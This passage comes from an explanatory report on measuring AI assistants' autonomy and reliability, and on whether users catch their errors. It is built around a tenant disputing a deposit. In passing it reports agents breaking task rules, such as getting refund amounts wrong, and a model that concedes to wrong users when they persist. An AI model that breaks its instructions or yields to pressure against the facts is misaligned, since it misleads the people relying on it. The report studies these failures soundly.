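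Morris and colleagues give an autonomous personal assistant as their example of level 5. They describe it as "not yet unlocked" and expect it to require a general system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults. OpenAI already sells a personal agent, but this doesn't contradict them, because they are estimating when such a system could succeed, and companies can sell agents before then. If their forecast is right, a tenant who turns off approvals gives her agent more freedom than its capability justifies, which is a useful warning.

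### Whether the levels predict anything, and whether raters agree

The main criticism of the ten-level scale was that it predicts little about complex work, and the newer scales should be judged by the same standard. No study seems to have shown that a level on any of them predicts users' errors, workload or reliance. Suitable experiments may exist under other names, but until someone finds them, designers shouldn't assume that moving from L4 to L3 will lead users to catch more mistakes.

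Some evidence on whether different people give the same rating comes from related scales. For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated work tasks, including the level of human agency feasible for each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.511, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers used additional reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together, so the initial agreement may have been lower. For comparison, *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index of how far agents could take over work tasks, set 0.60 in advance as the minimum acceptable alpha for its main rater. It can't report how well its human raters agreed with each other because nobody recorded which of them rated which task.

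In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two coders judged how much people had delegated to AI on a five-level scale. They chose the same level in 50% of cases and were never more than one level apart. Their weighted kappa, another measure of agreement, was 0.65. The version used there is:

κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance)

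Half the pairs differed by one level and the rest matched, so the average squared disagreement was 0.5. A kappa of 0.65 implies that the average would have been about 1.43 by chance. The coders did much better than chance because they avoided large disagreements, but they still chose different levels half the time. They then discussed each disagreement and settled on a single level, which evaluators of agents could also do.

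Agreement was much higher in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), where two researchers classified how much autonomy software developers said they would accept. Their kappa was 0.94 on a sample of 67 sets of answers. But classifying stated preferences is probably easier than watching an agent and deciding who is leading the work.

Feng's scale may do better than most in such a test, because two people can easily check whether a product has an off switch or lets users edit a plan. They might still disagree about whether a question from the agent is a consultation or a request for approval.

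### Using a scale for rules and communication

Like the driving levels, these scales can help people communicate even if they don't predict behaviour. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes research in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go. The tenant can at least tell what her job is from the word "approver", but not from "A.3".

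Rules are more demanding. If an agent's legal duties change between two levels, raters have to agree on the exact level, and being one level apart is no longer a small error. A rule that requires stricter oversight at higher levels also assumes that risk rises with the level. Feng and colleagues give a case where it hardly does. An L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval pose similar risks. (People may also approve without reading, in which case the approval adds little.)

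*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), published for the Responsible AI Institute, uses Feng's levels to assess risk. It is mainly for organisations that create their own agents. The assessor picks the agent's autonomy level and scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how far people can reverse its actions. L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. The overall risk is high if the agent is at L5 or if any dimension scores 3.

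Suppose a housing charity builds the deposit agent and uses this tool. An assessor could reasonably give the agent a 3 for reversibility, because the tenant may be unable to take back an email that accepts half the money. The overall risk rating is then high whether she approves every message or none. This result is cautious and easy to defend, but it doesn't help the charity choose the approval settings.

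Feng's list of controls is the most useful part of these proposals for that decision, because staff can try each control on the product. If the charity wants clients to be able to correct the wording of a letter and take over the negotiation, it should ask for L2, since an L4 agent may only let them approve or reject. It should also specify which messages need approval. A regulator who has to cover many kinds of agent would do better with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's separate ratings, which at least distinguish a program that can lose a game from one that can give away a tenant's deposit.

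## Stating how reliable an assistant is

An agent's level of autonomy doesn't indicate how often it gets things right, which buyers also need to know. Vendors often state this as a single percentage. That is reasonable for an alarm, but for a general-purpose assistant, even an accurate percentage can mislead most of the people who read it.

### Why one figure suited an alarm

An alarm has one function, which is to tell problems from non-problems. It can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a failure to signal a problem that exists, and a false alarm is a signal of one that doesn't. In a simulator, researchers also know the truth, because they planted the problems themselves. Every event therefore ends as a hit, a miss, a false alarm or a correct rejection (silence when nothing is wrong), and reliability is the share of correct responses:

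reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all events

A single reliability figure doesn't show how an assistant's errors divide between misses and false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a steering task with a joystick while an alert helped them spot approaching aircraft on a small traffic display. The alert correctly classified 60 of every 80 aircraft, so its reliability was 75%. In one experiment, its 20 errors were ten misses and ten false alarms. In the other, a more sensitive setting produced four misses and 16 false alarms, with the same reliability. With the more sensitive setting, pilots were less inclined to act on the alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

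False alarms can also make people less likely to trust the absence of an alarm. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to look for a target digit in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". When a quarter of the red cues were wrong, people stopped using the green cues as well, although 90% of those were right. Making the green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on how people responded to red ones. A designer could not have predicted this difference from the alarm's overall reliability alone.

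### The threshold of 0.70

The best-known use of the single figure is a threshold below which an aid does more harm than good. In a 2007 synthesis, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon collected experiments that compared people working with and without an imperfect aid. Each comparison scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scores of 2 or −2. A straight line fitted to these scores crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77. Some writers give 0.75 instead, including Wickens and Colcombe, who cite the synthesis for a threshold of "around" 0.75, which is inside the interval.

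The number of studies also varies with the source. The synthesis's abstract gives 20, while Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16, which yielded 35 comparisons. They re-examined the evidence on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which wanted to know whether a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough to give to more controllers.

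Rein and colleagues dropped studies without a proper unaided comparison and added three others, which left 12 studies and 34 comparisons. They also replaced the scores with an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between aided and unaided performance divided by the standard deviation. The line they fitted was:

*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This crosses zero at 0.65, close to the original result, but the confidence interval now runs from 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability accounted for about a quarter of the variation in *d*.

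Some of the uncertainty comes from the tasks, which include flying a helicopter, driving, screening baggage, controlling air traffic and identifying combatants. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and both came from the same research group and used similar simulated flying tasks. Without those two, there is no crossing point. In both, the aid helped with a side task while people were also flying. When people had only the aided task to do, every comparison favoured the aid, even at 67% reliability.

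The threshold is therefore mostly a finding about busy people, and the tenant who asks what her landlord may deduct has no competing task like flying. Wickens and Dixon also included only experiments in which people could see the raw data and knew that the aid made mistakes. A pilot can check the traffic display and overrule the alert, but the tenant has no such display for housing law and may not expect errors. One of these differences suggests a lower threshold for her and the other a higher one, so whether 0.70 applies to an assistant is unknown.

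Another reason not to apply the number to assistants is that whether an aid helps depends on how well its user would do without it. An alarm answers yes or no, so tossing a coin would be right half the time. If the tenant asks how many days her landlord has to return the money, a guess would be right far less often. An assistant that was right 60% of the time might do much better than she could alone, but much worse than a housing lawyer. People who use an assistant differ far more in how well they would do without it than the student pilots did.

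### The mix of tasks

Rein and colleagues got opposite results when they applied their threshold to the conflict-prediction tool. The tool checks pairs of aircraft, most of which will never come close to each other. Each pair it rightly ignores counts as a correct rejection, so its reliability depends on how many distant pairs the analyst includes. That reliability was above the confidence interval with the larger set of correct rejections and below it with none. One detection aid in their table caught only 40% of the events it was meant to find but still had a reliability of 95%, because the events were rare and it was usually correct not to give an alert.

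The analyst of an assistant faces the same choice about easy requests, and the range of tasks people bring makes it much harder to settle. Suppose an assistant is right on 95% of tasks of type X and 50% of tasks of type Y. If *x* is the share of a person's tasks that are of type X, the reliability that this person experiences is:

reliability = 0.95*x* + 0.50(1 − *x*)

For someone whose tasks are 90% X, this comes to 90.5%, and for someone whose tasks are 30% X, it comes to 63.5%. The assistant is the same, but the two results fall on opposite sides of the 0.70 threshold, which is reached when 44% of the tasks are X. These numbers are invented, but any vendor who publishes an average has assumed some value of *x*, usually without stating it.

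Both people should use the assistant for X and be wary of it for Y. The first person may be in more danger, because a long run of good answers on X doesn't show how unreliable the assistant is on Y. Evaluators should therefore publish a separate figure for each type of task, so that buyers can weight the figures by their own mix of tasks.

Giving a reliability figure for each type of question only works if the types are narrow enough. An assistant might average 80% on "legal questions" because it is right 95% of the time about one country's law and 65% of the time about another's. A tenant needs the figure for the country they live in.

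### The same average, run by run

Even for a single type of task, two quite different assistants can have the same average accuracy. Suppose two assistants each attempt the same 100 tasks many times, and both are 80% accurate. The first always passes the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second passes each task on 80% of attempts.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tell them apart with a measure of outcome consistency:

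*C* = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p*ₜ − 1)²

*T* is the number of tasks, and *p*ₜ is the success rate on task *t* over repeated runs. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)².

For the first assistant, *p* is 1 on 80 tasks and 0 on 20, so it scores 1, because 1² and (−1)² are both 1. For the second, *p* is 0.8 on every task, so it scores 0.6², or 0.36. If each assistant attempts every task five times, the first passes all five attempts on 80% of tasks, and the second on only 33% (0.8⁵).

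Rabanser and colleagues prefer the first kind of failure because a developer can identify the tasks that fail and put safeguards around them. A charity could send those 20 kinds of question to a human adviser. But consistency has a drawback for a tenant who has only her phone. If she asks the first assistant about a deadline three times and gets the same wrong date each time, the repetition looks like confirmation. The second would probably contradict itself, which at least gives her a reason to check. Taking the majority of five answers would raise the second assistant's accuracy to about 94% if its errors were independent, but voting would not help the first, because it repeats the same errors.

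Evaluators also need to report accuracy alongside the score, because an assistant that failed every task every time would be perfectly consistent. The score depends on the number of runs per task, since with few runs, luck makes results look more lopsided than they are. An assistant that passes every task half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it would score 0.2 on average, and the assistant that should score 0.36 would get about 0.49. Scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same number of runs.

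### Four dimensions of reliability

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that Rabanser and colleagues took from engineering fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They calculate it from the outcome score above, the similarity of the agent's actions from run to run, and the stability of its costs.

Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change a little. One measure of it is the agent's accuracy under some disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The disturbances are faults in the agent's tools, changes of format (such as "2:00 PM" for "14:00:00") and rewordings of the request. If an assistant answers 80% of deposit questions correctly in the evaluator's wording and 60% in tenants' own words, its robustness to rewording is 0.75.

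Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, and calculated a Brier score:

*P* = 1 − (1/*T*) Σᵢ (*c*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *c* is the confidence as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score combines calibration with discrimination, which is how well the confidence separates successes from failures. An agent can have one without the other. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. It scores 0.84. An equally accurate agent that reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong has good discrimination and scores 0.98.

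Safety here means only how much harm the agent does when it breaks a rule. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average and treat safety as a separate limit that an agent has to meet, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would lose almost nothing in an average.

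The reasoning is sound, but it is also an objection to the safety score itself. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks. A tenant would much prefer an agent that is occasionally careless with a booking reference to one that occasionally gives away her deposit, and she needs the counts at each level of severity to choose between them.

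### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with a simulated airline customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. They ran every model on each task five times, then tested it with five rewordings of each request and in an environment where tools had a 20% chance of failing.

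Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

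Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several did markedly worse when someone reworded the request, particularly on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. So a recent model may estimate fairly well how many of 100 open-ended tasks it got right but still be poor at identifying which ones.

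Recent models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting an amount of money wrong, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to negotiate over a deposit.

The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, which removes most of the deliberate randomness. An ordinary chat product may well run at a higher setting, so the results could overstate the consistency its users get. The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software, and a different one might change the results.

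### The objection that they publish a single score too

Rabanser and colleagues argue that one number is not enough, but they then average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall reliability score, which they plot against release date in the chart on their first page. A critic could fairly say that this score is misleading, like the single number it replaces.

They anticipate part of this, writing that the equal weights are only a default and that people should look at the measures that matter for their own application. For instance, someone who wants a brainstorming tool may not want consistency at all. They also concede that the choice of measures is subjective.

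The average hides some differences, though, including in their own results. An agent with 0.9 for consistency and 0.6 for predictability gets the same total as one with the scores reversed, if their robustness is equal. A company that runs an agent unattended overnight might want the more consistent one, while a charity whose staff check only the doubtful answers would want the more predictable one. The average also makes progress look slower than it might otherwise. Robustness to faults and to changes of format together make up two-ninths of the overall score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so that part had little room to rise.

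The main finding holds despite this criticism, because outcome consistency was low when measured alone. The overall score is a reasonable way to show a trend across 15 models, but a buyer choosing between two models should use the separate measures instead.

A more basic objection is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway. An agent that is always right is consistent by definition, and could truthfully report 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from always right on realistic tasks. As long as agents make mistakes, two with equal accuracy can differ in every way described above.

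### When nobody can mark the answer

All of these measures need someone to mark each result as a success or a failure, which is hard even for airline bookings. Of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors, such as wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose considerably on the corrected set, and so did predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when it is marked wrong.

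The tenant's four requests differ in how far anyone can mark them:

| Request | What a marker can judge | What an evaluator can report |
|---|---|---|
| What may a landlord deduct? | Each item, against the current law of the right place | Permitted deductions left out, and forbidden ones included |
| Is my case strong? | Experts disagree, and many disputes never get a ruling | Agreement with a panel, beside the panel's agreement with itself |
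| Draft a letter | No letter is the right one, but some are clearly wrong | The share of drafts with each serious fault |
| Send it and pursue the reply | Whether the agent kept to its instructions, but not whether it got the best deal | The number of breaches at each level of severity |

The categories of miss and false alarm are still useful for the first request. If the assistant leaves out a deduction that the law permits, the tenant may claim money she can't get, and if it includes one that the law forbids, she may give up money that is hers. An evaluator should count the two kinds of error separately, as with an alarm, because they have different consequences for her.

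For the second request, suppose ten housing advisers read her evidence, and six call the case strong and four call it weak. An assistant that gives a one-word verdict can agree with at most 60% of them. Over many cases like this one, even the best possible assistant would score below 0.70, and its score would reflect the advisers' disagreement more than its own ability. An evaluator could instead ask the assistant for the probability of winning in many real cases and use the Brier score to compare those probabilities with the rulings. But the disputes that reach a tribunal are probably not typical.

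Markers have to check the letter against a list of specific faults, such as the wrong sum, an invented statute or an admission about the stain. Two markers can agree on these even if they disagree about the tone. This produces a rate for each fault. Averaging the rates into a mark out of 100 would let good prose make up for an invented statute.

Evaluators often use a language model to do the marking. Rabanser and colleagues did this for safety, and acknowledge that it brings its own reliability problem. Like an alarm, the marker can miss real faults and flag sound work. Suppose it catches 90% of faulty letters and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 2% of the letters are faulty, it will flag 11.6% of them (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1), and about five out of six flags will be false alarms. Someone has to read the flagged letters and a sample of the others to get a meaningful fault rate.

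Markers also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound, and count it as a success if the system recognises that it lacks support for an answer and declines to give one. Suppose an assistant is asked 100 questions about deadlines. It answers 80 correctly, but in ten of those it relied on another country's law that happens to set the same deadline. It gets eight wrong and declines the other 12 for lack of support. A vendor could defend any of three reliability figures for this assistant. Marking only for correct answers gives 80%, and leaving out the declined questions gives 91%. The rule that Pan and colleagues propose gives 82%, because it counts the 70 soundly reasoned correct answers and the 12 declined questions as successes.

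### Where to set the bar for success

Time horizons show how much a result can depend on the success rate an evaluator requires. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses them to summarise how well agents handle long tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. It is not how long the agent can run. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it requires a higher success rate.

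Both come from a curve that relates success to task length. In a simplified form, it is:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of two and a half hours, a 95% horizon of 32 minutes, and a 99% horizon of six minutes. An agent described in a headline as "capable of ten-hour tasks" can therefore be unsafe to leave alone with a half-hour job.

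A reader also cannot work out an agent's 80% horizon from its 50% horizon alone. If two agents both have a 50% horizon of ten hours, one with a β of 2 has an 80% horizon of five hours, while one with a β of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of one hour. Horizons for very high success rates are also the least certain, because they depend on rare failures at short tasks, and a few errors in the answer key can look like failures of the agent.

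How reliable an assistant needs to be depends on what happens to its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that unpredictable failures on one task in ten may be tolerable in an assistant, but not in an agent that works alone. A 50% success rate might be enough for a programmer who can run the tests and discard a bad attempt, but the tenant can't take back an email in which her agent has accepted half the money. A lower success rate might be acceptable for drafts that she reads before sending, if she notices the errors.

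### When a single figure is enough

Classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't transfer directly to agents, because nobody has agreed what counts as a failure, what requests an agent will receive or what conditions it will work in. Pan and colleagues are more willing to keep the classical methods, and hold that a reliability claim is valid if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the intended users and conditions, and evidence that applies to the exact system in use.

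The two positions are compatible if the claim about reliability is narrow enough. A charity can define the task, the population of requests and the way of marking for one job, though nobody can define them for "help users with what they ask". For example, the charity might take 400 questions that its clients asked last year about deadlines for returning a deposit, in the clients' own wording, have a housing lawyer write the answers, and put each question to the assistant five times.

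Suppose the assistant gives the lawyer's answer in all five runs for 352 of the 400 questions. The charity can then state that the assistant was right every time on 88% of its clients' deadline questions, give or take about three percentage points. This single figure is sensible because it accounts for consistency, counting a question only if every run was right, and because it reflects the mix of questions that clients actually bring. To find out whether the assistant is worth having, the charity would also need to know how many of these questions clients get right without it.

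The figure would not apply to questions about repainting costs, or to clients of a charity in another country. Pan and colleagues also point out that evidence may stop being valid when the model, its instructions, its tools or the documents it searches change. The charity should therefore publish the date and version with the result, and keep the 400 questions to run again after an update.

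## Checking whether users can see the errors

Even if an assistant answers 88% of a charity's deadline questions correctly, the charity still has to find out what clients do with the wrong answers. An evaluator can spot these by comparing them with a lawyer's, but a client has only the text on her phone. If something about it makes her doubtful, she can check it before she acts, but otherwise she will probably send her landlord the wrong date.

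### Detecting, explaining and correcting

*Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) reviews research on how people deal with automation that goes wrong. It divides the work into detecting the error, explaining it and correcting it. A pilot might notice on the altimeter that the aircraft is too low, work out that the autopilot has stopped holding altitude, and climb back by hand. If an assistant gives the tenant a 14-day deadline taken from another country's law, she has to suspect the number, realise that it comes from the wrong country, and find the right deadline.

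McBride and colleagues sort the variables that affect this process into automation, person, task and emergent variables. Emergent variables, such as trust and workload, arise from a combination of the others. Whether the tenant detects the error probably depends most on what the answer shows her, how much she knows about renting and how much she trusts the assistant. To explain the error, she has to know that an assistant may assume a country without saying so. Whether she can correct it depends on how long the right answer takes to find and whether she has already sent the letter.

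People can sometimes correct an error without diagnosing it, for example by pressing "undo". Airline pilots in a simulator often noticed problems late and relied on the automation to recover. They seldom diagnosed the problems because they lacked the time or the knowledge. The tenant can similarly ask for a new answer, but an assistant that fails consistently will repeat the mistake.

### Failures that nobody notices

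When an airliner's autopilot disconnects, a warning normally sounds. A wrong answer from an assistant comes with no warning and reads like a right one. The error may also be an omission, as when a tenant asks which deductions are permitted and the assistant lists four but leaves out a fifth, so that every sentence in the answer is true.

Users often look for signs that fluent errors don't have. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports a survey in which 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs, and another 14% weren't sure. Of those who said they had, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. Checking for poor quality catches obviously bad answers but would miss well-written errors. The survey results also cover only the errors that participants noticed.

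Classical automation also sometimes failed without users noticing. McBride and colleagues mention two flights whose crews did not realise that the autopilot was no longer controlling the aircraft as they supposed. In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were investigating a landing-gear light when the autopilot stopped holding altitude, probably because someone had nudged the control column. A brief chime sounded, but nobody reacted, and the aircraft descended gradually into the Everglades. On China Airlines Flight 006, in 1985, an engine lost power and the autopilot compensated, which hid how serious the problem had become. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered.

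Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the fault in such cases lies in poor feedback. The equipment works properly in normal conditions, but when a situation exceeds its abilities, it doesn't give people enough information to see this. His diagnosis fits assistants well, but the remedy is harder to apply. An autopilot's designer can measure and display how much the autopilot is correcting to keep the wings level, but an assistant that assumes the wrong country may produce its answer with no extra effort, leaving its designer no similar signal to display.

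The crew of Flight 401 could still have found the error by glancing at an altimeter, but the tenant may not learn that her deadline was wrong until her claim fails weeks later.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory is the standard way to measure whether someone can see errors. Here the tenant is the detector and a wrong answer is the signal, whereas with an alarm the machine is the detector and the person responds to it. The tenant's hit rate (*H*) is the share of wrong answers that she flags as doubtful, and her false-alarm rate (*F*) is the share of right answers that she flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, defines the two rates the same way.

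The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion, that wrong answers arouse more on average, and that she flags an answer when her suspicion passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe her:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well a user tells wrong answers from right ones, and 0 means that she can't. The criterion, *c*, measures where she sets her threshold for flagging an answer as wrong. Someone who flags everything has a hit rate of 100% but no sensitivity, so a hit rate alone is not evidence of skill.

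Suppose the tenant flags 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, which gives a *d′* of 1.29. The table shows the average results when she reads 100 answers from a weaker assistant and 100 from a better one.

| | 10 wrong answers in 100 | 2 wrong answers in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she flags | 6 | 1.2 |
| Right answers she flags | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| All flags | 19.5 | 15.9 |
| Justified flags | About 1 in 3 | About 1 in 13 |
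| Errors that pass | 4 | 0.8 |

The better assistant is safer because fewer errors get past the user. But she has nearly as many doubts to check, and most of them now turn out to be unfounded. If each doubt takes ten minutes to settle, she spends about half an hour per error caught with the weaker assistant and more than two hours with the better one. Checking therefore feels less worthwhile as the assistant improves, although the remaining errors may be just as harmful.

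A sensible person might respond by flagging less. If she reduces her false alarms from 15% to 5% and her sensitivity (her ability to spot errors) stays the same, her hit rate falls from 60% to 36%, so she misses most of the errors. Researchers who study how people supervise machines call a similar problem the automation conundrum. As *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes it, more reliable automation makes a supervisor less likely to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

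### What readers catch in practice

The invented tenant is much better at this than the people in the largest of these experiments. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from three older models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Each person read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. The answers were to trivia questions and to multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

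The researchers measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information that people did not get from the explanations.

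An AUC of 0.59 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.32, on the usual assumption of equal-variance normal distributions. Someone with that sensitivity who flagged 15% of right answers as wrong would catch only 24% of wrong ones.

Overruling the model didn't help either. On the multiple-choice questions, people gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, but the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

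Steyvers and colleagues tested people under hard conditions. They chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and the researchers told those judging trivia answers not to look anything up. The results therefore show how much readers can tell from the text alone. A tenant who opens the statute could do much better, but the text rarely gives her a reason to open it.

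A smaller experiment used a newer model and errors that were easier to spot. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people, many of them in analytical jobs, to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical-thinking questions. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but not the reasoning before it, so a careful reader could find the contradiction without outside knowledge.

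The first two columns of figures below come from their estimates, with the acceptance rate for correct answers converted to a false-alarm rate. The *d′* values are calculated from those two columns.

| Length of answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.32 |

When answers were short, participants rejected right and wrong ones about equally often, so their judgments didn't help identify errors. Even at the answer length where they judged best, they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Some participants noticed that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning, but Friedman and colleagues report that people often deferred to the conclusion anyway.

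Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length answers may be a "sweet spot", but the evidence is weak because each question had an answer of only one length. The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so each length had only two or three, and the medium ones may just have contained more obvious errors. Steyvers and colleagues tested length better by showing different people the same question with explanations of different lengths. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 0.54, against 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence). Designers have good reason to avoid padding, but not to aim for a particular number of words.

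Knowledge of the subject helps less than one might hope. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts examined answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any specific type of hallucination, and one noticed a false citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. (How trained and untrained users differ is a separate problem.)

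*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) used electrodes to record the brain activity of 27 people as they read AI-generated text. Their responses to false and accurate words differed only when they correctly recognised the error. This gives little support for the idea that readers feel a vague unease about errors they can't name, a feeling that designers could teach them to act on. A study of this size could miss a faint signal, but an app can't rely on one.

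### When the user objects

Once the tenant has found an error, she may have to persuade the assistant to correct it. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measures how often models concede when a user disagrees with them. Here, a concession is a hit if the user is right and a false alarm if the user is wrong.

How often GPT-6 Luna Pro conceded depended heavily on how the user objected. When users objected plainly or mentioned their identity, the model conceded to 40% of those who were right and 3% of those who were wrong. When users persisted, it conceded to 83% and 21%, respectively. Persistence made the model readier to concede (the criterion fell from 1.08 to −0.07) but hardly changed how well it distinguished users who were right from those who were wrong (sensitivity, or *d′*, rose from 1.63 to 1.72).

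If the tenant politely objects once, the assistant may well defend its mistake, and if she insists, its agreement is weaker evidence that she is right. Mentioning a source had an intermediate effect, with concessions to 70% of users who were right and 14% of those who were wrong. She would do better to check the statute herself and then tell the assistant which deadline to use than to rely on its agreement.

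### Source links and expressed uncertainty

A source link shows the tenant what an answer is supposedly based on. To check the answer, she has to open the page, find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim, which may take nearly as long as looking up the law herself. The link may also be wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) cites research in which 45% of AI responses had at least one significant problem, and faulty sourcing was prominent among the problems. A working link to an outdated law or another country's law could do more harm than a dead link because it appears to support the answer.

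People may also not open the link. In comments published by the Flight Safety Foundation, a pilot who checks other pilots said that most of those he flew with did not back up the automation with raw data. That is one person's impression, but those pilots had the data in front of them. A designer can make checking easier by quoting the relevant sentence beside the link, with the country and the date. The tenant can then compare that sentence with the answer and open the page if the sentence looks out of place. None of the experiments above tested links, so a charity should measure how often clients use them before counting them as a safeguard.

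Expressions of uncertainty take much less time to read, since they can be as short as "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues tried wording that expressed three degrees of confidence, and people adjusted their estimates of the models' accuracy accordingly. The researchers then simulated an assistant whose wording followed its internal confidence. They divided the models' confidence into three levels, "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the level. In this subset, people's estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

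The improvement came from selecting existing data, so nobody in the experiment had used an assistant that behaved this way throughout. People might learn to trust such an assistant more over time, or they might start to ignore the phrases. The wording is also limited by how well the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the tenant adopted the best model's confidence as her own (an AUC of 0.78) and flagged 15% of right answers, she would catch only about 52% of the wrong ones, which is about twice what readers managed unaided.

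Giorgino (2026) goes further in *AI and the PI*, an opinion piece about running a research laboratory, and says that a model's confident wording provides no useful evidence. The experiments nearly support this claim for default wording. However, the wording can be useful evidence if a developer ties it to something that predicts errors, and the tenant cannot tell whether the developer has done this.

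### Highlighting, second models and tests

Highlighting marks the words most likely to be wrong, so the tenant can check a date instead of a whole letter. Deciding what to mark is difficult. A developer might colour every word to which the model gave a low probability, but a low probability often means only that several wordings would do. The model may split its probability between "please" and "kindly" but give a high probability to a false deadline that appeared many times in its training text. Highlighting also can't mark an omission, and readers may take unmarked text as approved, so a trial should count errors in the unmarked text separately.

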